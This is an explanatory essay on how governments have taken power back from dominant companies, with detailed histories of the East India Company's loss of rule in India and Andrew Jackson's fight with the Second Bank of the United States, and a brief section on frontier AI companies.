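# How States Have Taken Power Back from Overmighty Corporations

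## What counts as a state taking power back from a company

Reassertion is a state's recovery of a power that a company had gained. The power may be plainly governmental, such as command of an army, or it may be control over something a country cannot do without, such as credit, fuel or telephones. Governments have recovered such powers, or tried to, for about 250 years through statutes, lawsuits, seizures and arrests. In 2026, several governments are in dispute with the companies that train the most capable AI models.

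Corporate power can take very different forms, as the English East India Company and Google show. In 1803 the East India Company, a London-based trading firm, had a private army of nearly 200,000 men, twice the size of the British army, according to the Lowy Institute's *Book review* of a history by William Dalrymple. It also collected taxes, minted coins and ran courts (Srivastava 2022, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*). Google, which has no soldiers and levies no taxes, for years handled about 90 percent of internet searches in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice, and in 2024 a federal court ruled that it had broken the law to keep that position.

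The companies differ widely, and so do the outcomes. In 1858 the British government took over the East India Company's rule in India. The American government won its case against Google but did not take over any part of the company. Google had to give up exclusive contracts and share some search data with rivals, but it kept its browser because the judge declined to order a sale, according to WBHM's public radio report *In a major antitrust ruling, a judge lets Google keep Chrome*. The similarity between the two cases is fairly narrow. In each, a company had been making decisions for a large population that could not easily go elsewhere, and a public authority ended or limited its freedom to do so.

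Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, a study of governments and AI companies, define power as the ability of either side to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. This definition is workable but very broad, since it covers any firm that lobbies effectively. A company holds a power usually left to states when it commands armed force, levies taxes, controls the supply of money, runs a service that people need and cannot get elsewhere, or can block a government's policy by refusing to cooperate. Size by itself is a poor guide. Singh and Reuel point out that Google, Amazon and OpenAI are valued at more than the yearly output of many small countries, but this compares a stock of wealth with a yearly flow, and neither figure is a measure of whether a company must obey a government or the reverse.

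### Where a company's powers come from

Corporations exist only because the law says they do. In the 1819 US Supreme Court case *Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, Chief Justice Marshall called the corporation a "mere creature of law" with no attributes beyond those given by its charter, the state's grant that creates the company and sets its privileges. The law lets a group of people own property, sign contracts and go to court as if they were one person who never dies. Ciepley points out in *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* that the corporation itself therefore owns the factories and bank balances, and that shareholders own only their shares, though they are often called the company's "owners". The board controls the corporation's property, and its authority to do so comes from the charter.

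Not every legal scholar accepts this. In *Corporate Law, Antitrust, and the History of Democratic Control*, Meagher describes how a rival theory, which treats the corporation as a bundle of private contracts among investors, workers and suppliers, displaced the older one in the later twentieth century. The dispute is largely over whom boards should serve. Under either theory, a company needs courts to recognise its title to property and enforce its contracts, so a state has at least some power over any company that does business in its territory.

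A state cannot always change a corporation's charter at will, however. In the Dartmouth case, New Hampshire's legislature had enlarged a private college's board and let the state's executive appoint the new trustees. Marshall ruled that the college's charter was a contract, and that the US Constitution forbids a state to impair it. But he said a legislature may act on its own judgment where a charter grants political power or creates a body to help administer the government. By that reasoning, a company that governs territory has weaker legal protection than a private college. Marshall added that nobody in Britain questioned Parliament's power to annul corporate rights, and that Parliament held back only because using this power might shock public opinion. Meagher reports that American states responded to the ruling by writing clauses into new charters that reserved the right to change or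 revoke them.

The oldest way for a company to gain public power was to get it from a government. The Roman Republic had too few officials to tax its provinces, so it auctioned the job to companies, which kept whatever they collected above their bid. *Fireside Friday* (2021), an essay on the history blog A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry, notes that reforms under Caesar and Augustus ended some of the largest of these contracts, which makes the reforms a very early case of a state taking power back.

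The trading companies of the seventeenth century received far more. They were company-states, companies that also governed, and Phillips and Sharman write in *Outsourcing Empire* that their charters gave them powers of war, peace and rule. The English Company could raise its own forces from 1661 and mint its own money from 1677. Srivastava explains that rulers then saw little wrong with sharing sovereignty in this way, and they also had practical reasons for it, since a voyage to Asia took about five months. But people were disputing whose power it was by the 1680s, when the Company took an unlicensed trader, Thomas Sandys, to court and he replied that its monopoly was void. The Company pointed out that it, not the Crown, maintained the forts and diplomacy that made the trade possible. Sandys's side answered that this made it a sort of republic. The Company won, but on the ground that the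 king alone had power over the trade, as he had over war and peace.

Other companies came to hold public powers without any such grant. During the nineteenth century, Britain and the American states began to let anyone form a company for any lawful purpose. Meagher explains that some American states then competed for registration fees by dropping the old limits on a company's size and on its owning shares in other companies. A firm could now gain control of most of a country's lamp oil without any legislature having decided that it should.

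A company needs even less to veto a policy. Singh and Reuel say it can do so by refusing to comply with orders on censorship or data, moving to a country with laxer rules, or merely threatening to move.

### The instruments

States have seven main instruments against an overmighty company. The table puts them in rough order of what they cost the owners.

| Instrument | What passes to the state | What the owners keep |
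|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The final say over particular conduct, such as prices or safety | The company, and every decision the rules do not cover |
| Conditions on a charter | A say over what the company may do, how big it may grow and how long it may last | The company, for as long as it meets the terms |
| Antitrust suit | The power, through a court, to forbid practices or open the market to rivals | The whole company, minus the forbidden advantage |
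| Divestiture | Usually nothing; the separated business goes to new managers or a buyer | Shares in the pieces, or the money from the sale |
| Temporary seizure | Management of the business during an emergency | Title to the property, usually payment for its use, and the business itself afterwards |
| Nationalization | Ownership and management | Compensation, if the state pays any |
| Criminal prosecution | Custody of the people convicted, and any fines or forfeited assets | Whatever the sentence leaves them; the company may carry on under others |

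Regulation includes measures as different as safety inspections and export bans. Singh and Reuel mention that states could cut AI companies off from state-backed electricity grids or restrict their access to chips, and either step could stop a company from operating. The most extreme form of regulation is soft nationalization, in which the state controls a company's decisions without owning it.

Governments had more control over companies when each charter was granted individually. According to Meagher, charters usually limited a company's trades, capital and debts, and set a fixed lifespan, sometimes of 20 years or less. A company that wanted to continue beyond that had to ask for more time. If a company broke its terms, the state could bring a *quo warranto* action, a procedure of medieval origin that requires the holder of a privilege to prove his right to it, and a court could then revoke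 the charter. Most American states still have the procedure in their statutes but seldom use it. England abolished its version in 1938, though a minister can still ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest.

Antitrust law prohibits monopolizing a market and making agreements that restrain competition. The government must prove a violation in court, and a judge then decides the remedy. In the Google search case, the order on remedies came nearly five years after the October 2020 complaint. Many suits end earlier in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The heaviest remedy is divestiture, a forced sale or spin-off of part of a company. In the best-known example, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*, a lower federal court found a violation in 1909 and ordered Standard Oil dissolved. The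 company appealed, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order.

Governments temporarily seize companies mostly during wars, including in response to wartime strikes. Officials run the business, or direct its existing managers to run it, until the emergency passes. The owners keep title, so even a very abrupt seizure can leave little trace ten years later.

Nationalization is the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership, with or without payment. Expropriation is a broader term for the state taking property from its owners, also with or without compensation. Ciepley's distinction between shares and assets matters in practice. A government that takes the shares becomes the shareholder of a working company, with its staff, contracts and debts. A government that takes only the assets, such as the wells and the refinery, leaves the old shareholders with a company that owns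 little except a claim for compensation. If shareholders receive a full price, what they lose is mainly control.

Prosecution comes last because it can put people in prison, but the order is rough, since a fine on an executive is less severe than the seizure of an oilfield without compensation. A conviction also doesn't necessarily move power from the company to the state. It does when officials use the case, or the threat of one, to make an owner sell or obey.

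### Five questions to ask of each case

The same instrument has worked against one company and failed against another, so the circumstances need as much attention as the law. Five questions cover the circumstances that vary most from case to case.

1. Who controlled armed force and the courts? A company with soldiers could in principle resist an order, while a company without them can only argue, delay and appeal. Even the armed ones have not fought their home governments at the end: neither the English nor the Dutch East India Company used force to resist its own dissolution, as A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry points out.
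2. What legal hold did the state have? An expiring charter gives a government a date on which it can simply decline to renew. Against a company with its headquarters abroad, the government may have little beyond its control of the ground the company's wells stand on.
3. Could the state run or replace what the company did? A government that seizes the railways and cannot keep the trains moving has mainly hurt itself. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where the technology industry produced 17.7 percent of national output in 2024, and argue that such dependence lets companies discourage strict oversight by threatening to leave.
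4. Who wanted action, and who resisted? Rivals, customers and workers often want it. Resistance may come from inside the government. At one time customs duties on the East India Company's imports brought in a tenth of the British exchequer's revenue, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*, and ministers were slow to interfere while the profits lasted.
5. What event opened the way? Complaints can pile up for decades before a war, a bankruptcy, a revolt or an election makes action possible.

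### Who loses, who gains and who benefits

When a government beats a company, any of three things can happen without the others: the company loses power, the state gains it, or the public ends up better off. People tend to assume that all three have happened.

The federal government gained no refineries from the breakup of Standard Oil. *Reappraising Standard Oil*, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says the breakup also tripled John D. Rockefeller's wealth. The company had already lost some of its power before the court acted. Its share of American refining fell from as much as 90 percent in the late nineteenth century to under 70 percent by 1911, after new oil discoveries and the arrival of competitors. The market, as well as the state, therefore contributed to the company's loss of power.

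In India the state did gain power. After the uprising of 1857, the Crown took political control, moved the Company's European regiments into the British Army and rebuilt the rest as the Indian Army, according to the National Army Museum. The gain lasted. A review of Phillips and Sharman's book in Connections says that European governments later chartered new companies to carry the cost of their colonies, but would no longer share the rights of war, rule and diplomacy with them. But for Indians, one unelected foreign ruler had replaced another. A Collection of Unmitigated Pedantry calls company rule brutally exploitative and adds that direct colonial rule was not always much better.

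A state can also grow stronger without the company losing anything, so an official who announces that the state has brought a company under control may be describing a partnership. Singh and Reuel object to treating the relationship as zero-sum, because an AI company that supplies surveillance tools or weapons strengthens its government, and a government that subsidises research or gives AI companies priority access to chips strengthens those companies.

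Whether the public benefits is a separate question, which requires evidence about prices, the quality of the service, and whether people can vote out or sue whoever now holds the power. Marshall complained that New Hampshire had turned a college into "a machine entirely subservient to the will of government". Meagher notes that the American colonists, who threw the East India Company's tea into Boston harbour, also used their own colonies' charters to protect themselves from the king. A company can protect people from a bad government, and a dictator can nationalize it with a decree worded much like an act of parliament.

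### Superhuman AI

A frontier AI company is one that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best human experts at most of the work companies and states do to gain and keep power. That work includes research, engineering, persuading voters, managing supplies, planning military operations and finding the weak points in a rival's position. The AI need not be conscious or have aims of its own, since a company could use it purely as a tool.

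As of late 2026, AI surpasses experts in some fields, including parts of mathematics, but not in all the work that confers power, and no company has shown a system that meets the definition. If one did, the first and third questions would change, because the company's government might have no other way to get the work done and might already depend on the company's models in its army and courts.

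## The East India Company, 1757–1874

No other company has governed as many people as the English East India Company. Parliament gradually took that power away from it between 1773 and 1858.

### From trade to taxation

For its first century and a half, the Company mostly bought textiles, spices and tea, operating from ports it occupied with the permission of Asian rulers. In Bengal, a rich province of the declining Mughal Empire, quarrels over its trading rights led to battle at Plassey in June 1757, where Robert Clive's troops defeated the nawab, the province's ruler. One of the nawab's generals, Mir Jafar, helped the Company win, and it then put him on the throne. *The Corporation that Changed the World* (Robins, 2006) calls the battle the Company's "most successful business deal", since it brought in £2.5 million for the Company and £234,000 for Clive. The Company won again at Buxar in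 1764, and the next year the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani* of Bengal, the right to collect taxes from more than 10 million people.

The Company used tax revenue to buy goods that it had previously bought with silver, and to pay soldiers, who conquered more people for it to tax.

Historians disagree about how sharp a break Plassey was. Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company had been a government since the seventeenth century, with courts, taxes and subjects in Bombay and Madras, and that Plassey enlarged that government. Phillips and Sharman think the mixture of trade and rule explains why such companies did well. Srivastava, working from the records of the Company's meetings between 1678 and 1795, finds that its managers first described their authority as a loan from Crown and Parliament and later as their own. In her account, this claim, made in London,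 pushed British politicians towards the view that sovereignty belongs to the state alone and cannot be shared.

### The loan of 1773

Ministers at first wanted the Company's money more than they wanted responsibility for India. From 1767 the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year. According to *The policy-makers* (Bowen, 2009), few members of Parliament before 1772 thought Indian policy was their business. Only nineteen of those elected in 1768 had ever been to the subcontinent, and seven of them were Company directors.

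Then the Company ran out of cash. Its wars were expensive, a famine in Bengal in 1770 killed between one and ten million people by Robins's estimate, and shareholders had been drawing dividends from revenues that fell short of their hopes. When a banking panic spread from London in June 1772, the directors had to ask the government for help. Lord North's ministry lent them £1.4 million, with conditions set by Parliament. As UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains, the Company had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories. The Regulating Act of 1773 put a governor-general and a council of four in overall charge of those territories and required the directors to show ministers their correspondence on political and financial affairs. North also let the Company ship its unsold tea straight to America, which led to the Boston Tea Party.

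The Act had an obvious gap. Ministers could now read the Company's mail, but no office in Whitehall had the job of answering it.

### The double government

Charles James Fox tried to settle the matter outright in 1783. His India Bill would have given seven commissioners, named in the bill and all his political allies, the power to govern the Company and appoint its officials. The Commons passed it, but the Company campaigned hard against it. George III, who detested Fox, let the peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as his enemy. In December the Lords rejected the bill by 95 votes to 76, and the king dismissed the ministry. The most damaging objection had been that whoever appointed the Company's officials could reward many supporters with jobs.

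Prime Minister William Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a Board of Control, six government appointees who could direct the Company's policy, but let the directors keep control of appointments to Company jobs. Pitt's aim, quoted in *The East India Company 1784-1834* (Philips, 1940), was to give the Crown "the power of guiding the politics of India" with as little scope for corruption as possible.

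Contemporaries called the result double government. The directors' staff in Leadenhall Street drafted the orders for India, and the Board in Westminster could rewrite anything that was not purely commercial. The directors then had to send the Board's version. The Board could send orders about war and diplomacy through a Secret Committee of three directors without the other 21 seeing them. The shareholders, who had been able to overrule the directors, could no longer overturn a decision the Board had approved.

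In law the directors nominated the governor-general, but in practice ministers usually chose him and left the directors a veto. The directors could still recall a governor-general on their own authority, and they still filled the junior posts, appointing an average of about 40 civil servants, 240 army cadets and 30 assistant surgeons a year between 1793 and 1812.

Philips found the directors much less docile than the statute implies. The Secret Committee protested against the Board's drafts, sent some back and often wrote secret dispatches itself. Until near the end of the period he studied, a united Court of Directors could resist a ministry. But neither the Court nor the Board could reliably stop a war. The directors consistently opposed conquest, yet Lord Wellesley and Lord Hastings, the two governors-general who did most to enlarge the Company's territory, both ignored the policy laid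 down in London.

Parliament also tried prosecution. In 1788 Edmund Burke opened the impeachment of Warren Hastings, the first governor-general (a different man from the later Lord Hastings), for abuses of power in India. The Lords acquitted him in 1795.

### The Company's friends in the Commons

In an August 2026 New York Times essay, which also appeared in DT Next as *How the worlds most powerful company was dismantled*, the historian William Dalrymple blames lobbying for how long all this took. He writes that around one in 20 MPs sat on the Company's board, more than a fifth of its directors sat in Parliament at some point, and around 40 percent of MPs were shareholders.

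The first figure cannot be right. The Commons had 558 members before 1801, so one in 20 would be 28, but the board had only 24 seats. Even counting the six directors taking a compulsory year off at any time, 28 of the 30 would have had to be MPs at once. The claim about directors' careers is believable. Philips's lists of MPs include Nathaniel Smith, William Devaynes and Charles Grant, each of whom held the Company's chair or deputy chair for several years.

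Dalrymple's figure of 40 percent is harder to test, because he applies it to the crisis of 1772 and Philips's counts start later. It looks too high for the later period. Philips found 60 MPs with East India connections in July 1784, including directors, shipowners, City merchants and returned Company servants. He adds that members whose only connection was their stock seldom numbered more than 100. Even if all 60 also held stock, the total would be 160, or under 30 percent of the House.

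Philips's own figures are better evidence for Dalrymple's general point. The East India group grew to 103 MPs in October 1806 and had shrunk to 45 by 1834. The directors had their greatest successes against ministers between 1802 and 1806 and were weakest at the end, when they had the fewest supporters in the House. However, these MPs were never a party and seldom acted together except on Indian business.

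### Losing the trade, 1813 and 1833

Seventeenth-century kings had licensed the Company's rivals whenever it suited them. In 1641 Charles I forced the Company to lend him its stock of pepper, worth £63,283. Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England*, finds that after 1744 governments reopened the monopoly only when a charter ran out. This made the Company more secure, but it also meant that its opponents knew when to challenge it.

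The Company's charter came up for renewal in the winter of 1813, and Parliament then opened the India trade to other British merchants. The Company had lost many of its connections to the governing party in the election that followed the assassination of the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, the previous May. Ministers had also come to think they must accommodate manufacturers in the north of England who wanted to sell to India. Customs revenue from Indian goods had been falling, so the Treasury had less to lose from opening the trade. Parliament left the Company the China trade, since the duties on tea were rising sharply, but the Act also declared the Crown sovereign over the Company's territories.

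The China monopoly lasted another twenty years. It earned the Company more than £1 million a year, which helped cover the deficits of its government in India. Merchants outside London hated the monopoly, and they and their allies sent Parliament 257 petitions in 1829–30 alone. The president of the Board of Control, whose father, Charles Grant, had chaired the Company, told the directors that the monopoly would end and that the Company could go on governing India only if it gave up all trade.

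According to Philips, the shareholders cared about little except their dividend, which Grant offered to guarantee out of Indian revenues. When the chairmen hesitated over his other conditions, he threatened to propose a plan for governing India without the Company, and they gave way. Henry Tucker, one of the few directors who wanted a fight, called it a "species of slow suicide". Grant later dropped some of his demands, including a royal veto on the recall of governors-general. Philips thinks he did so because he hoped to become governor-general himself and needed the directors' goodwill. Thomas Babington Macaulay, then the Board's secretary, took the bill through the Commons, where attendance rarely passed 150.

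The directors still had their patronage. Macaulay had written a form of competitive examination into the 1833 Act, but with the Board's help the directors obtained an amending act in 1837 and kept making appointments as before. In 1853 Parliament opened the civil service to competition. It also cut the number of directors from 24 to 18, six of them chosen by the Crown, and for the first time renewed the Company's powers with no fixed term, until Parliament decided otherwise.

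### Rebellion and the Act of 1858

On 10 May 1857 Indian soldiers of the Company's Bengal Army mutinied at Meerut and marched on Delhi. They had heard that their new cartridges were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile Hindus and Muslims. Many also came from Awadh, a kingdom the Company had annexed the year before. Most of the Bengal Army's Indian regiments mutinied or broke up, and civilians across much of northern India joined the revolt. British forces retook Delhi in September and Lucknow the following March. Dalrymple estimates that hundreds of thousands of people died.

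Around the turn of the year, while the fighting continued, Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, told the directors that he would bring in a bill to put India under the Crown. They asked on what grounds, and Earl Grey complained in the Lords on 25 March 1858 that they had received a "short and most unceremonious answer", according to UK Parliament's record of the debate.

Palmerston introduced the bill on 12 February. He disclaimed hostility to the Company and criticised the system of double government. In Britain, he said, those who administer must answer to Parliament. Yet the chief work of governing India lay with directors elected by stockholders, who needed no connection with India beyond their stock. He argued that responsibility was so divided that no one could say who held it, and that dispatches went back and forth between two London offices while events in India moved on. He proposed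 to replace this system with a minister and a small council, all nominated by the Crown.

John Stuart Mill, the philosopher, wrote the Company's defence. He had worked at East India House since 1823 and now headed the office that drafted its dispatches. He began the petition by recalling that the Company had won India at its own expense, while ministries under Parliament's control were losing America. He then argued against Palmerston that ministers had held the final say under double government for over seventy years, so they shared the blame for anything that had gone wrong. He thought it odd to cure misgovernment by removing the junior partner and giving everything to the senior one. Mill also held that a minister for India needed advisers who knew the country and did not owe him their jobs, or India would become a prize in party politics.

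Mill was right that the Company had not had the final say, but this argument did it little good because the Company was also asking to be left in charge.

Thomas Baring, an MP who had presided over a select committee on India, moved an amendment saying that it was wrong to legislate while parts of India were still at war. The House rejected it on 18 February by 318 votes to 173. Lord Ellenborough told the Lords in March that since the vote the Company's position had been "very little more important than that of any other body of English gentlemen". Ellenborough had been governor-general until the directors recalled him in 1844 against the cabinet's wishes.

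The day after the vote, Palmerston's government fell over an unrelated bill on conspiracy to murder. The Conservatives who replaced it had almost all supported Baring's amendment, but they gave the Company no reprieve. According to UK Parliament's record of the Commons debate of 26 April, Benjamin Disraeli, who led the new government in that House, still called the amendment wise but said ministers could not ignore so large a majority or its effect on opinion in England and India.

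The parties now argued over the council. Disraeli wanted eighteen members, with the Crown nominating half of them from men with long experience of India. Without such a council, he said, a minister who knew nothing of the country would depend on his clerks, and nobody in London would be competent to check the governor-general, who would have more power than any despot. His scheme attracted ridicule and he had to withdraw it, but much of the idea survived.

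The Government of India Act, which became law on 2 August 1858, transferred the Company's territories, treaties, revenues and armed forces to the Crown. A secretary of state took over the powers of both the directors and the Board, advised by a fifteen-member Council of India. Most council members had to have served or lived in India for at least ten years. The secretary could overrule the council on most matters, but could not spend Indian revenue without a majority of its votes. The outgoing directors chose seven of the first fifteen members from among themselves and former directors.

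### The soldiers

Parliament transferred the Company's troops on their existing terms of service, without asking them. In the spring of 1859 thousands of its European soldiers protested, and some refused duty, in what became known as the White Mutiny. They said they had enlisted with the Company and that nobody could hand them to another employer without their consent. They wanted either a discharge or a new enlistment bounty. The authorities in India had just put down a mutiny and did not want to use force against men who had helped them, so they refused the bounty but offered discharges with a passage home. About 10,000 men accepted.

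These men were disputing their pay and contracts, not trying to restore the Company. Their dispute was the closest any of the Company's own forces came to resisting the transfer.

### What the stockholders received

Parliament fixed the Company's dividend at 8 percent in 1784 and at 10½ percent in 1793. When the Company gave up its trade in 1833, Parliament kept the rate at 10½ percent and charged the dividend to the revenues of India. On a capital of £6 million, the dividend came to £630,000 a year, or about £25 million over forty years. Indian taxpayers continued to pay it to shareholders after 1858, when the Company no longer had any trade or territory.

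The 1833 Act also set the terms for ending the arrangement. From April 1874 Parliament could buy out the stock at £200 for every £100, and £2 million of the Company's commercial assets went into a fund that was to grow until it covered the £12 million this would cost. The 1858 Act left these terms unchanged. In 1873 Parliament ordered the stock redeemed at the agreed price and the Company dissolved, and it ceased to exist on 1 June 1874. It closed that year because that was the first year in which its stockholders could be paid off. The Company had had no expiry date since 1853, although Dalrymple says that its charter expired, and Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint* repeats this in a report on his essay.

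### Was the Company still strong in 1858?

Dalrymple concludes that "States can master corporations", and Common Dreams adds that this holds even for corporations with private armies. Most of the evidence suggests that the Company was no longer at full strength in 1858, which makes the case less encouraging for governments. By then it had lost its trade, its control of policy, its right to appoint civil servants and its fixed term of rule. Philips thinks the directors had lost their independence by 1834, and that Parliament should have taken direct responsibility for India then. In 1857 the Company also lost most of its largest army and needed British regiments to recover northern India.

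The directors in Leadenhall Street kept some power. As late as 1844, they defeated the government by recalling Ellenborough. *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4 (1937)* says that the system set up in 1784 did not fundamentally change until 1858. But that system gave ministers final authority over policy from the start, though how often the directors could make them hesitate to use it changed over the years.

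The Company was probably at its strongest in London between 1802 and 1806, when ministers gave way to it. Parliament made its gains when the Company needed a loan in 1773 and a new charter in 1813 and 1833. Parliament could take the Company's powers one at a time because the Company was legally a British subject with its head office, its stockholders and most of its directors' fortunes in London, and because the owners kept their income at each stage.

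Dalrymple compares the Company with today's technology companies. He points out that SpaceX launched about three-quarters of everything put into orbit in 2025, and that in 2022 its owner, Elon Musk, declined to provide satellite coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, reportedly frustrating a Ukrainian naval operation. He also counts roughly one lobbyist from the biggest technology firms for every two members of Congress. These are fair parallels to the Company's hold on shipping, its part in decisions of war and peace, and its friends in the Commons. The historian Joshua Ehrlich, interviewed in Ehrlich and Venkat (*CASI Deep Dive*), adds that both the Company and the technology firms have taken up science and education, long regarded as the state's business.

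Dalrymple thinks governments still have the tools to control corporations and lack only the will to use them. But the most useful tool against the Company was a charter that expired about every twenty years, and American technology companies' charters normally last indefinitely. A legislature that wants to renegotiate with them has to start the process itself, without an expiry date to prompt it.

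### What changed for Indians

In a proclamation read out across India on 1 November 1858, Queen Victoria promised to respect the treaties with Indian princes, to annex no more territory, to leave religion alone and to admit qualified subjects of any race to public office. The princes gained most, because the Crown gave up the Company's practice of annexing states whose rulers died without a natural heir. The Company had annexed several states this way in its last decade.

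For most other people the change was small. The same officials collected the same taxes, and opium still brought in about a sixth of the revenue in the 1860s, according to Dalrymple. The government made India pay for suppressing the rebellion, as well as for the dividend. It rebuilt the army with about one British soldier to every two Indians, and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands. Indians could sit the civil service examination, but only in London, and none passed until Satyendranath Tagore in 1863. The secretary of state answered to a Parliament in which India had no seats, and no Indian sat on his council until 1907.

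## Andrew Jackson and the Second Bank of the United States, 1816–1841

Parliament took away some of the East India Company's privileges over successive renewals. President Andrew Jackson went further with the Second Bank of the United States, vetoing the renewal of its charter in 1832. The Bank was a mostly private company that held the federal government's money and could make other banks lend more or less. Congress had chartered it in 1816 for twenty years, and the federal charter expired in 1836.

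### A private bank with a public job

Congress had let the charter of the first national bank lapse in 1811. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the governing party thought the bank unconstitutional and, with the debts of the Revolution largely repaid, unnecessary. In 1812 the country went to war with Britain. The government had trouble borrowing, and many state-chartered banks stopped exchanging their paper notes for specie (gold and silver coin). President James Madison had opposed the first bank in 1791, but he signed the second bank's charter in April 1816.

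The new Bank had $35 million in capital, and the government held a fifth of the shares. The U.S. president appointed five of its 25 directors. The Bank eventually had 25 branches, according to Hill's *The Second Bank of the United States*, a Federal Reserve history. It did about 20 percent of the country's bank lending and owned 30 to 40 percent of the specie, according to Economic Historian's *The Second Bank of the United States*.

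The Bank's power over other banks came from holding the federal government's deposits. The country had no national paper money, so each bank printed notes that promised the bearer coin on demand. Importers paid customs duties mostly in these notes, and customs collectors deposited them with the Bank. This made the Bank a creditor of every bank whose notes it received. It could demand coin for the notes immediately or keep them in its vault.

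Suppose a state bank has $20,000 in coin, $100,000 out on loan and $100,000 of its notes in circulation, and its directors want to keep a dollar of coin for every five dollars of notes. Importers pay $10,000 of those notes in duties, and the Bank presents them for coin. The state bank now has $10,000 in coin against $90,000 of notes. To restore its ratio, it must reduce its notes to $50,000, so it calls in $40,000 of loans, which the borrowers repay in its own notes. The demand for $10,000 has led it to cut its lending by 40 percent. The Bank could instead have let the state bank go on lending as before by keeping the notes in its vault, or made it run out of coin by saving up $25,000 of notes and presenting them all in one morning.

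When the Bank used this power with restraint, it stopped state banks from printing more notes than they could honour. But its first president, William Jones, lent recklessly. His successor, Langdon Cheves, then demanded so much specie that many state banks went bankrupt, which made the depression after 1819 worse. Nicholas Biddle, a wealthy Philadelphian who took over in 1823, ran the Bank far better, and the currency was in good condition when Jackson took office in 1829.

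Biddle was worse at explaining his work than at doing it. When a Senate committee asked whether the Bank had ever oppressed the state banks, he answered "never", but added that it could have destroyed nearly all of them. Hammond (1947), in *Jackson, Biddle, and the Bank of the United States*, admires Biddle's banking but says that a decent man would not boast of choosing not to be a burglar. Jackson later used Biddle's remark against the Bank.

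### Newspapers and congressmen

Jackson brought up the Bank's charter more than six years before it expired. In his first annual message to Congress, in December 1829 (excerpted online as *Jackson's First Message To The Bank*), he said that the stockholders would probably ask for a renewal and that many citizens doubted whether the Bank was constitutional or useful. He also said it had failed to provide a sound currency. Hammond calls this plainly untrue in the ordinary sense of the words, but Jackson thought only gold and silver were sound.

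Campbell's *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War* describes Biddle's response as one of the first nationwide corporate lobbies. Between early 1830 and July 1832 the Bank spent $50,000 to $100,000 on printing. It also lent about $100,000 to newspaper editors and perhaps $150,000 to $200,000 to congressmen. In early 1831 Biddle sent confidential agents to the legislatures of Pennsylvania and New York, some of them carrying bribe money. Senator Daniel Webster, who spoke for renewal, had borrowed from the Bank and was a director of its Boston branch.

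The Bank's defenders said that an editor or a congressman with good security had as much right to a loan as anyone else. They could also point out that Jackson's party had its own publicity machine, which used the jobs and reach of the Post Office. But Biddle made some of the loans secretly and on his own authority, so it was hard to tell ordinary lending from buying support, and the five government directors could not easily find out. In December 1833, a North Carolina newspaper printed an attack, now in the DigitalNC archive, that accused the Bank of hiding important decisions from the government by making them in a committee chosen by the Bank's president.

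### The veto

Biddle applied to renew the Bank's charter in January 1832, four years early and in an election year. He faintly hoped that Jackson might sign before the election, and was sure he would not sign after it. He also expected that candidates for Congress would have to declare their positions on the Bank, and that two-thirds would support it, according to Varsity Tutors' *Part 2 of Daniel Webster and the War on the Second Bank*. The bill passed the House by 107 votes to 85 and the Senate by 28 to 20. To override a veto on the same turnout, the Bank's supporters would have needed 128 votes in the House and 32 in the Senate.

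Jackson vetoed the bill on 10 July. The Supreme Court had upheld the Bank in 1819, but he answered that the president and Congress must each judge the Constitution for themselves. He also argued that the bill was a gift to the rich. He estimated that the Bank's monopoly was worth $17 million, yet Congress was selling it to the existing stockholders for $3 million. Foreigners held more than $8 million of the stock, so some of the profit would go abroad. More broadly, he objected to giving so much power to a few men whom the people could not remove.

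Hammond agrees with an earlier historian that the economic reasoning in Jackson's veto message was "beneath contempt". The message's complaint about accountability was stronger because, as Hill concedes, Congress, the president and the voters had no effective way to regulate the Bank. Biddle thought the message was so bad that it would help the Bank, and he had 30,000 copies printed and distributed. Jackson won re-election in November 1832 with 219 electoral votes to Henry Clay's 49.

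### The deposits and the squeeze

The Bank's charter had more than three years to run, but Jackson did not want to leave the government's money there until it expired. Only the secretary of the Treasury could lawfully move the money. Jackson replaced one reluctant secretary, Louis McLane, and in September 1833 dismissed the next, William Duane, who had been in office less than four months and had refused to give the order. The third, Roger Taney, gave it, though the House had resolved that the deposits were safe in the Bank.

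By the end of the year, the Bank had lost most of its roughly $10 million in federal deposits. It also lost its hold on the state banks, because the notes that importers paid in duties now went elsewhere. Taney chose state banks friendly to the administration to hold the government's money, and opponents called them "pet banks". He gave these banks drafts on the Bank so that they could defend themselves if it demanded their coin, and then had to plead with them not to cash the drafts.

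Biddle retaliated by raising interest rates and calling in loans. State banks and merchants that depended on the Bank had to tighten their own credit, which forced farmers and manufacturers to repay debts quickly or cut production. The slump, which some historians call "Biddle's Panic", lasted from the autumn of 1833 to the summer of 1834.

Hammond defends part of the contraction, since a bank that is about to close has to reduce its lending. Campbell finds it both understandable and vindictive. Biddle wrote to the head of the Boston branch in January 1834 that "nothing but the evidence of suffering" would move Congress. The timing also counts against him, because the board went back to normal lending in the summer of 1834, after Congress had adjourned without granting a new charter. If the charter's approaching expiry had been the main reason for the contraction, the board should have continued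 it.

At first Jackson's opponents gained from the distress. They were forming a new party, the Whigs, and had a majority in the Senate, which censured the president on 28 March 1834. According to a draft of the resolution, printed with a speech by Senator Southard, Jackson had taken a power "dangerous to the liberties of the people" by dismissing Duane in order to remove the deposits. No other president has received such a censure from the Senate. The censure did not return the deposits to the Bank, and in 1837 a Democratic majority struck it from the record.

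The squeeze had meanwhile turned people against the Bank. Jackson had told them that a few private men who were displeased with the government could ruin their livelihoods, and Biddle had now shown that they could. The squeeze most directly hurt merchants who needed the Bank's credit, and they were among its natural supporters. By Campbell's account, Biddle lost the support of merchants, farmers, friendly governors and even members of his own board. In April the House voted that the Bank "ought not to be rechartered" and that the deposits should stay where they were. The Whigs then did badly in that year's congressional elections.

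### What the stockholders kept

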